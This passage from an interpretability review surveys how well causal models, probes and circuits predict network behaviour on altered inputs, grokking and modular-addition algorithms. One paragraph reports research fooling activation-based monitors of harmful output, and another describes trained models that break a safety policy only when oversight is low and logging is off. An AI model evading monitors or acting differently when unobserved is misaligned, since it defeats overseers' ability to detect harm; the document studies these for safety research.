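These changes lowered Llama's accuracy by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

The best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether Llama's answer came from the causal variable. Suppose Llama answers "Austria" to a Japanese prompt about Vienna:

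1. Save the activations that hold the country variable in this run.
2. Run Llama on a familiar prompt about another city, with the saved values in place of its own country variable.
3. Check whether Llama now answers "Austria".
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and take the share of successes as the score.

For a new input $x$, a variable $V$ and familiar inputs $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, the score is

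$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big\{\text{output on } b_i \text{ with } V \leftarrow V(x) \ \text{ is the one the causal model predicts}\big\}.$$

This is an IIA in which the new input is always the source. A low score suggests that something other than the variable helped to produce the original answer, so the method predicts that the answer is wrong. It should be worse at detecting errors that arise because the variable itself has the wrong value. If the country variable for Vienna held Germany, Llama might answer "Germany" after every swap, so its original wrong answer would get a perfect score.

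Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps once the variable has been found. A linear classifier learns from familiar inputs to tell the variable's possible values apart. On a new input, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. This score is meant to be low when the activations lie between two values or far from all of them.

The researchers compared these methods with Llama's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave the words of its answer. They also trained probes on activations at various places, including the last token of the prompt, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored every method by its AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

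On familiar prompts, no method was best throughout. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on indirect object identification, but on prices it scored 0.907, compared with 0.955 for a probe on the last token. The altered prompts separated the methods more clearly:

| Alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Probe on the causal variable | Probe on the last token | Best confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
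| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.806 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Another currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Prompt in Japanese | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.908 |
| Example cities from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Extra multiple-choice option | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Reworded Harry Potter request | 0.772 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation did best for eight of the ten alterations and improved AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84% over the earlier methods. One exception was the longer Harry Potter passages, where it scored 0.860 and the best confidence-based method scored 0.931. Value probing was less reliable, scoring only 0.611 with Chinese names.

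The probes test causal role more cleanly, because they differ only in where they read the activations. Averaged over the ten alterations, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.78, a probe on the last token 0.71, and a probe on parts without the relevant causal role 0.68. The true advantage over the last token may be larger, because in the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks the causal variable was itself at the last token, so the two probes were practically the same.

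The advantage of causal variables also grew as the prompts became harder. In the country task, the prompt contained two example cities from a single country. When that country was Vietnam, Llama got 89% of answers right, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, Llama's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

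Variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better until IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because Llama computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Predicting mistakes requires a variable computed after the step that goes wrong.

### What the check doesn't predict

These scores measure only how well the methods predict whether Llama's answer is right. None of the methods predicts which wrong country Llama will name. The researchers also needed Llama's activations on the new prompt, and counterfactual simulation usually needs Llama's answer too.

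For some of the tasks, an ordinary rule would do better than checking Llama's activations. In one, comparing three prices is enough to tell whether Llama's answer is right. The activation check would be useful where nobody knows the right answer, but researchers can't measure its accuracy in those cases.

The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in use. Llama was right 91% of the time with the changed currency symbol. At that rate, if a warning system caught 80% of the wrong answers and also flagged 25% of the right ones, about three out of four warnings would be false.

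### Attention patterns that forecast a rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made forecasts about how networks would behave on unseen inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could learn either to check the nesting or to compare the two totals. On a new string such as "())(", the totals match but the nesting is wrong, so the two rules give different answers.

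All the networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they differed widely from one another on new ones. Some mostly followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A third group of 18 networks accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis. They couldn't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the ones they should reject. This rule described their behaviour on new strings almost perfectly, but nothing in their behaviour on familiar strings suggested it.

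To predict which rule a network would apply to new strings, the researchers looked at its attention on familiar ones. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where, counting from the left, there have been more closing than opening parentheses. Some attention heads clearly separated these positions from the others when the network was about to answer. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of the networks that did so, 68% had such a head.

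How a network was built and trained sometimes predicted its behaviour better than its heads did. In a test on networks held back from the analysis, the presence of such a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUC of 0.85, while the network's size and weight decay, a training setting, predicted it with an AUC of 0.95. But for combinations of depth and weight decay that weren't in the data used to fit the predictor, these two settings did barely better than chance, at 0.54, while the heads still gave 0.73.

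The researchers then made every head spread its attention evenly, to test whether the networks depended on these patterns. The result depended on the type of head:

- Some heads always attended more to the positions that broke the nesting rule. Networks with these heads followed the rule less after the change, as we would expect if the heads helped to implement it.
- Other heads attended to those positions only if the last position also broke the rule, and otherwise attended to the rest. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change.

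So the second type of head predicts the nesting rule but works against it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testing the heads on familiar strings alone would therefore have revealed little about what they do on new ones.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and cause in 79 transformers trained to form questions by moving the right auxiliary to the front. Networks with a head that attended to the main auxiliary tended to follow the grammatical rule on new sentences, but disabling these heads changed the networks' behaviour by less than one percentage point. Knowing whether a network had such a head also improved prediction only modestly. Of the networks with one, 76% followed the grammatical rule, but the published figures imply that about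 67% of all the networks did, and that using the head to predict each network's rule would be right about 72% of the time.

### Does causal role matter?

The researchers who tested Llama concluded that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. The parentheses networks are a counterexample. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, because air pressure affects both. Similarly, something about training may have produced both the nesting rule and the heads that predict it.

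The Llama study compares many inputs given to one network, while the other study compares many networks on one kind of new input. A feature that merely accompanies a rule can help with the second comparison as long as the networks were trained in similar ways. The heads' AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when Li and colleagues applied them to unfamiliar training settings, as we would expect of a correlation that depends on training.

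Predictors therefore seem to be more robust when they have a causal role, though they don't seem to need one. The parentheses experiment doesn't show that causal models forecast badly, because it didn't include one. Spreading out a head's attention tests whether the network depends on that attention pattern, not whether it has a variable for "the nesting has been broken" that would control its answer if researchers swapped the variable's value between strings. Such a variable might forecast the rule better than the heads do.

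Li and colleagues are content with prediction. They compare their approach with genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance, and argue that we can treat a hierarchical mechanism as a useful part of a theory without insisting that it is real. That is reasonable if we only want to choose between networks. To repair a network, we would also need to know which of the two kinds of head to keep.

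### A circuit on altered prompts

Studies of circuits show in more detail what stays the same when the input changes. Wang and colleagues had described GPT-2's method for indirect object identification roughly as "find the names, drop the one that is repeated and output the other". In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this description on prompts where the method should fail. In one prompt, John and Mary had gone to a store, Mary was happy, and the final words were "John gave a drink to", so both names were repeated. Another prompt had an extra sentence about Mary, so her name appeared more often than John's.

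The table shows how strongly the full network and the original circuit preferred the right name, measured by the logit difference:

| Prompt | Full network | Original circuit | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 still preferred "Mary", so the simple algorithm made the wrong prediction. The circuit also preferred "Mary", but this match is misleading because it results from how circuits are tested. Researchers disable every connection outside the circuit, which in this case removed the paths by which the second "Mary" would have reached the heads that detect repetition. Only the second "John" still reached them, so the circuit always correctly suppressed "John" and did better than GPT-2 itself.

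When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections. They needed to add only 10 connections when Mary appeared twice and 20 when she appeared three times. The resulting circuits recovered about 77% of the full network's preference. The short algorithm used to describe the original circuit did not carry over to these prompts, even though the components were almost unchanged.

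A better causal model would have to include the order of the names. GPT-2 did better when the right name came first in the prompt, and one head that passes on information about earlier tokens attended mostly to whichever name came first. The original circuit's faithfulness score showed none of this.

### When different inputs need different circuits

Other tasks transfer less well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. In three language models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

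The clearest failure came from prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This resembles the change in mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found across positions in a list. By contrast, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants of a copying task.

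A circuit can also have high faithfulness when it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, that circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on the sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on the sums. The combined circuit mostly contained parts of these two circuits, so its good scores wouldn't justify a prediction about a third task.

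Faithfulness isn't a reliable way to choose between circuits, even for held-out prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares equal-sized circuits for the same task by how often they give the full model's answer on such prompts. In the main comparison, the circuit that looked more faithful did worse in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. For circuits found by EAP-IG, this rose to 46% when the researchers replaced the missing activations with averages, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

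Individual features can also change their role. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested features that respond to particular names in indirect object identification. When the prompts were reworded, the features still responded to those names, but their effect on the answer became much weaker. A monitor that only checked whether a feature was active would have missed the change.

One response is to look for circuits that change less with the data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) produces "certified" circuits by leaving out components whose importance is sensitive to such changes. The researchers found circuits in an image classifier using a standard set of photographs, then searched again using different kinds of images of the same things. Certified circuits generally overlapped more between the two searches than ordinary ones did, but both kinds of circuit varied a great deal on one set of especially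 unusual images.

### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats changes in a circuit as information about the network. If a model adds numbers by one general method, the same connections should matter for short and long numbers. Sun measures the importance of each connection $e$ by how much removing it changes a performance score $L$:

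$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without connection $e$, and $y$ is the right answer to $x$. To measure how similar the circuits for two kinds of input are, we rank the connections by importance for each kind and correlate the rankings. A model is stable if the average correlation stays high for every relevant way of dividing the inputs.

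Sun compared the circuits that the language model Gemma-2-2B uses for 64 kinds of sum, defined by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. The circuits formed about five groups. Sums with the longer number first used different circuits from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the answer. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

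The language model Phi-1.5 showed a similar pattern with logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" doesn't change its value. But Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and adding parentheses lowered its performance by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the value. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its performance was steadier.

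Instability is therefore a bad sign only if we already know that the inputs require the same method. The results are also closer to an explanation of known failures than a forecast, because Sun measured the circuits on the same kinds of sum and expression as the errors. A forecast would use circuits for numbers of up to, say, five digits to predict which models fail on eight-digit numbers. A stable circuit also doesn't guarantee a good method, since a network could apply the same wrong method to every input.

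### When the network itself changes

Further training changes a network's weights, and developers often replace one model with another. A common objection is that mechanistic explanations apply only to the system researchers studied and stop applying when it changes. Networks can also produce the same behaviour in several ways. When McGrath and colleagues removed layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B in 2023, the rest of the network typically restored about 70% of the original output.

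More worryingly, Bailey and colleagues (2024) fooled monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. They found additions to the prompt that kept the output harmful but made the activations look harmless. In one experiment, they retrained the monitor after each attack, and new attacks still succeeded more than 70 times. The explanation behind the monitor could therefore fail without any change to the model's weights. These monitors used probes, sparse autoencoders and detectors of unusual activations, so we don't know whether counterfactual simulation would be harder to fool.

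The objection also applies to rules. In McCoy and colleagues' question-formation experiments, networks with the same architecture learned different rules when only the random seed changed. Short programs that predict length generalisation avoid this problem only because they describe tasks and architectures rather than particular networks.

We can test whether a causal model still describes a network after the network changes. We keep the alignment map fixed, repeat the swaps in the changed network and see whether IIA falls. If it does, the high-level model might still be right, with its variables now in different places. To check, we would have to fit a new map and test it on fresh inputs.

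Joshi and colleagues make a broader version of this point. Showing that a change to a model's activations makes it refuse the prompts tested doesn't show that the same change will work on a new kind of attack. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. They suggest using the theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Researchers would have to specify how new inputs differ from familiar ones and argue that the relevant mechanism stays the same. It is not yet known whether such conditions can predict which changes to a language model will carry over to new inputs.

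### Rules found with and without internal evidence

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing ordinary rules with evidence from inside a network. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each of which used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. In one scenario, a model might agree to break a safety policy only if oversight was low and logging was off.

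A second language model saw ten decisions and wrote a rule, which a third applied to 90 other inputs. In some conditions, the second model also received the output of one interpretability tool. If the network had learned to explain its real rule, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. If it gave no explanation or a false one, accuracy improved by 3–5 percentage points with gradients, which show how sensitive the decision is to each fact. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

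So looking inside a network can help us find a better rule, but the benefit was small even though every network followed a simple rule. Zhong and colleagues didn't test a causal model's own predictions, because the second model had to turn all the evidence into a rule. The new inputs were also the same kind as the examples.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out a harder test that is now under way, a competition on mathematical reasoning. Entrants receive an olympiad problem that a model has solved. They must predict from that problem whether the model will still be right after a specified kind of change, such as different side lengths in a triangle. In the organisers' trials with an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.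 Neither method uses a causal model, and nobody has one to test on problems like these.

### A direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well a causal model and a set of rules predict behaviour on the same new inputs. Such a comparison is needed when two explanations fit everything seen so far. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that makes gender errors. The model might rely on a person's profession or represent gender directly. Both explanations pass repeated tests on familiar data, so researchers must compare their predictions on other data to decide which one should guide a repair.

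The string task from earlier would make a good experiment. We could train 200 small transformers to accept strings in which a "b" comes directly after an "a". Each training string would contain at most two different letters from "a", "b" and "c". On these strings, the intended rule always agrees with a looser one that accepts a "b" anywhere after an "a". The rules disagree on "acb", which contains all three letters, a combination the models would not have seen in training.

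Three teams would then forecast what each network does on strings with all three letters:

- The rules team sees the network's answers to familiar strings and its training settings.
- The attention team can also see its activations.
- The causal team can also swap activations between familiar strings.

The causal team may have an advantage, because cancelling a match in a string like "abb" has different effects under the two methods. To make the contest fair, all the teams would see how a separate group of networks behaved on the new strings, so that the rules team could learn which method is more common.

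The teams would have to commit to an answer for every network and string before anyone ran them, including the answers they expected to be wrong. The four criteria from earlier would then apply. If the causal team couldn't find a variable in a network, it could decline to predict, but this would lower its coverage.

A second round should use much longer strings, where a short program might predict success without access to the networks. To do better than that program, the causal team would have to identify which networks fail. In both rounds, the causal team should also be compared with the attention team. If the attention team did as well, observing activations would be enough to predict how these networks behave, and the swaps would be needed only to explain or change that behaviour.

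## Why does training produce mechanisms that generalise?

In the experiment just proposed, 200 networks would train on the same kinds of string, but they would probably not all learn the same rule. A causal model of a trained network could show which rule it follows, but not why training produced that rule. Researchers have studied that question mostly in small networks, where they can watch a mechanism form.

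### Memorising first and generalising later

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition on a clock with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

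The finished network places each number on circles and adds the angles, much as GPT-J seems to do with ordinary sums. On a clock with $P$ positions, let $w = 2\pi k/P$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The network combines the two inputs using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

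$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.

Take 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, so that each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and the number 3 has cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the position of one o'clock. But the neighbouring answers also score 0.87, so a little noise could cause a mistake. A second hand with $k = 5$, which moves 150 degrees per hour, separates them:

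| Possible answer | Score for $k = 1$ | Score for $k = 5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 possible answers, a single wave would score the right answer only 0.0015 above the runner-up. The trained network used waves of five frequencies, and a weighted sum of them explained 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except the five from the scores reduced its loss by 70%.

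### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to study earlier stages of training. They measured the test loss with only those frequencies left in the output (the restricted loss) and the training loss with those frequencies removed (the excluded loss).

| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
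| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorises the training pairs without using the five frequencies. In the long middle phase, it comes to depend on those frequencies even for pairs it has already memorised, while its ordinary training and test losses barely change. Test loss drops only when the network loses what it memorised, which until then interferes with its answers on new pairs.

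Weight decay seems to drive this change. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight moves towards zero unless it reduces the loss enough to offset the shrinkage. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation that Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this explanation, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever produces confident answers with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra training pair, but the generalising circuit needs the same weights however many pairs there are. So above some critical amount of data, the generalising circuit should win. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network which had already grokked would go back to memorising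 if they continued training it on less than this amount, and it did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) also found a threshold for how much of the addition table a network must see.

Researchers could not have used these measures to forecast the jump, because they learned which frequencies to track from the finished network. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used a measure that does not depend on knowing the frequencies. At each stage, they fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the remaining pairs. In 20 networks trained on a clock with 31 positions, the new output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden layer could therefore support generalisation before the original output layer made good use of it. Training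 loss varied by less than 8% while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that work on several tasks without knowledge of the tasks' structure, though these measures reveal less about the algorithm. None of this shows that large language models learn in the same way, but linear alignments for Pythia-410M also improved roughly in step with its accuracy.

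### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes similar networks that do modular addition in different ways. The networks represent numbers as positions on a circle. Some transformers added the two numbers' angles, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. This requires multiplying signals from the two numbers, which attention makes possible. Transformers with fixed, uniform attention took the midpoint between the two positions, which the paper calls the Pizza algorithm. For any answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which pizza-like slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

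The score for an answer $c$ is then roughly

$$\big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the centre as their midpoint, and so do 2 and 8, so this circle can't be used to distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs with particular differences. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, whereas a Clock network with three circles still had 100% accuracy.

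The researchers could move networks from one algorithm to the other by changing how much of the attention was learned rather than uniform. The switch was sharp, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they used the Clock. Many networks fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles.

All of these networks give the right answer for every pair, so the rule "add and take the remainder" predicts their ordinary behaviour perfectly. Knowing the algorithm helps only in predicting what happens when someone alters the network, for example by removing a circle.

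*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, numbers that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

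Networks seem to do this approximately, even on clocks with a prime number of hours. In the 12-hour example, the hand with $k = 1$ scores 12, 1 and 2 highest, and the hand with $k = 5$ scores 1, 6 and 8 highest, so only 1 is on both lists. The exact theorem requires lists that fit together perfectly, but a network can add up many approximate scores instead.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ frequencies at random on a clock with $n$ positions, the right answer beats every other by more than a share $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

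$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a lead of 10% with 90% probability, five frequencies are enough on a clock with 59 positions, and 13 on a clock with a million. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size in both kinds of transformer and in ordinary multilayer networks. The exception was a network with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number. It used about $n/2$ frequencies, and the researchers don't know why adding a layer or learned embeddings changes this.

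Several of the same researchers followed up with *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which examined hundreds of networks, as well as published examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In the first layer after attention, both kinds represented the sums as a disc of midpoints, as the Pizza algorithm requires. They conclude that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. But Zhong and colleagues had found that the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in their Pizza example and much less in their Clock example. A shared representation in one layer doesn't explain why the outputs varied in this way.

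Which description is better depends on what we want to predict. The abstract algorithm is more useful for guessing how many frequencies a new network will have, but we need the more detailed account to work out which sums the network will get wrong after we remove a circle. The abstract algorithm is also easier for a network to satisfy, because it doesn't specify how the network combines its two inputs. Choosing between a rule and a causal model involves the same trade-off, but here both descriptions refer to the network's internals.

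### Building in a causal structure

Researchers can also train a network to implement a mechanism they have chosen. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training. Researchers choose a causal model and decide before training which activations should hold each of its variables. They then swap those activations between inputs and adjust the network's weights until its output matches the causal model's prediction. DAS adjusts an alignment map instead of the weights.

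One of their examples is a network that answers yes only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and it answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is always right, but it fails some swaps. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying $h_1$ gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers no. If $h_1$ stood for the first input, the answer would be yes. One training update on a failed swap changed the weights enough to raise IIA from 81.25% to 100%, without changing any ordinary answer.

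A harder test used a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer: 0 to 3 meant top right, 4 to 6 meant bottom left, and 7 to 9 meant bottom right. During training, some digits never appeared in certain places. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test put digits in places where they had not appeared during training.

| Training method | Accuracy on training grids | Accuracy on test grids |
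|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.10% | 0.00% |
| Also learning to read each digit | 99.64% | 0.00% |
| Extra grids made by swapping pieces of images | 99.40% | 90.90% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.60% | 93.93% |
| The same, but without swaps between places | 99.41% | 0.09% |

So a causal structure can greatly improve generalisation, but a high IIA on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee it. The network in the last row had an IIA of 99.47% on training grids and still failed almost completely on the test. The successful version also swapped activations between different places, such as putting those for a 2 at the bottom left into the top right. This trained the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. It also exposed the network to combinations missing from the training data, which may explain why swapping pieces of the images worked nearly as well.

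The gains varied more in a second task, which required a network to turn commands into movements on a grid. Interchange intervention training raised accuracy from 41.67% to 65.65% on unfamiliar combinations involving size. On unfamiliar directions of movement, it raised accuracy only from 0% to 0.26%, or to 14.72% when the researchers also trained the network to output the distances it had to move.

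If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network on the inputs covered by the swaps. Researchers still have to know the right causal model and choose suitable places in the network for its variables. Geiger and colleagues found that placing variables in activations close to the digit network's output worked badly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different choices can give different results.

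### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Another approach is to prove that some kinds of generalisation require causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Like the grill equations, this model describes the world, not the agent's internal computation.

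A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and an agent scores a point for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one. We now force it to rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes $q + 0.3(1-q)$, so a perfect agent starts carrying the umbrella when this passes 50%, at $q = 2/7$. Someone who didn't know the original chance of rain could work backwards from that switching point:

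$$p = \frac{0.5 - 2/7}{1 - 2/7} = 0.3.$$

We can also find out what causes rain. If we force a barometer to read low, the agent's switching point should stay the same. If we lower the air pressure itself, the switching point should move. By repeating this for many changes, Richens and Everitt can recover the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's score.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

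- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and responds optimally to it. The changes include forcing any variable to any value, transforming its value in other ways, and random mixtures of these.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, and whoever recovers the causal model knows how the agent scores points.

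The result can also fail in a few finely balanced environments. If the agent isn't perfect, we can still recover an approximate causal model, though we may miss weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Conversely, anyone who has the right causal model can work out how to adapt to such changes.

The proof uses only the agent's decisions to recover the causal model. A huge table that listed the best decision for every change would satisfy the theorem, even if it had no internal variable for air pressure. The theorem therefore implies that the agent's behaviour contains the causal information, but not that a search with DAS would find it in a particular set of activations.

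The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will produce such an agent. Records of pressure and barometer readings can be equally consistent with either one causing the other. Something besides the data would have to lead a network trained only on those records to learn that pressure causes the readings.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned the physics behind them. The transformer predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further on related tasks, such as predicting the force on a planet, it didn't apply Newtonian mechanics. The formulas they found to fit its predicted forces differed between samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity.

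This doesn't contradict the theorem, because predicting similar orbits doesn't require adapting to every kind of change. An astronomer can predict where a planet will be next month by continuing its ellipse, without knowing anything about forces. That method would fail if the mass of the sun doubled, whereas Newton's laws would still work. A network that adapted to all such changes would have to contain the causal information in some form.

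The experiment is limited evidence about the original mechanism, because the extra training changed the network, and a network might contain a useful variable but fail to use it on a new task with little training. Researchers could test this by looking for a variable for the force in the original network and swapping its value between two orbits. If the network used that variable, the planet's predicted path should bend accordingly. Even so, the failure to apply the physics to the new task is direct evidence about generalisation, since accurate prediction on one task was a poor guide to what the network would do on the next.

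### Does learning favour short descriptions?

According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a network's inductive biases determine which of the functions that fit its training data it learns. These biases are tendencies built into its architecture and training. A common proposal is that they favour functions with short descriptions. Training would then tend to produce a compact algorithm rather than a list of memorised answers, and the algorithm would also be more likely to work on new inputs.

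One argument involves counting weight settings. Suppose a mechanism works as long as $k$ bits of a network's weights have the right values, and the other bits can be anything. A random setting of the weights then implements it with probability $2^{-k}$. A mechanism that needs 100 bits would be about a million times more common than one that needs 120. Training may find common mechanisms more easily than rare ones, although it doesn't choose weights at random.

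Grokking fits this explanation. Each answer on the 113-position clock takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so memorising the 3,830 training answers takes roughly 26,000 bits. If the general method took 7,000 bits, it would be shorter than memorisation above about 1,000 training pairs. But weight decay penalises large weights, not long descriptions, and a solution with smaller weights doesn't always have a shorter description.

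The two functions at the start of this report, $x_1$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$, show the argument's appeal and its weakness. Without weight decay, the 5 would never change, because $x_2$ was always 0 in training. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay would shrink it to about 0.03 after 5,000 steps. The network would then be very close to the simpler function, which would help only if the right answer on new inputs were $x_1$ rather than $x_1 + 5x_2$. Similarly, the rule of moving the first auxiliary is short and fits the training questions, but it isn't the correct rule for English.

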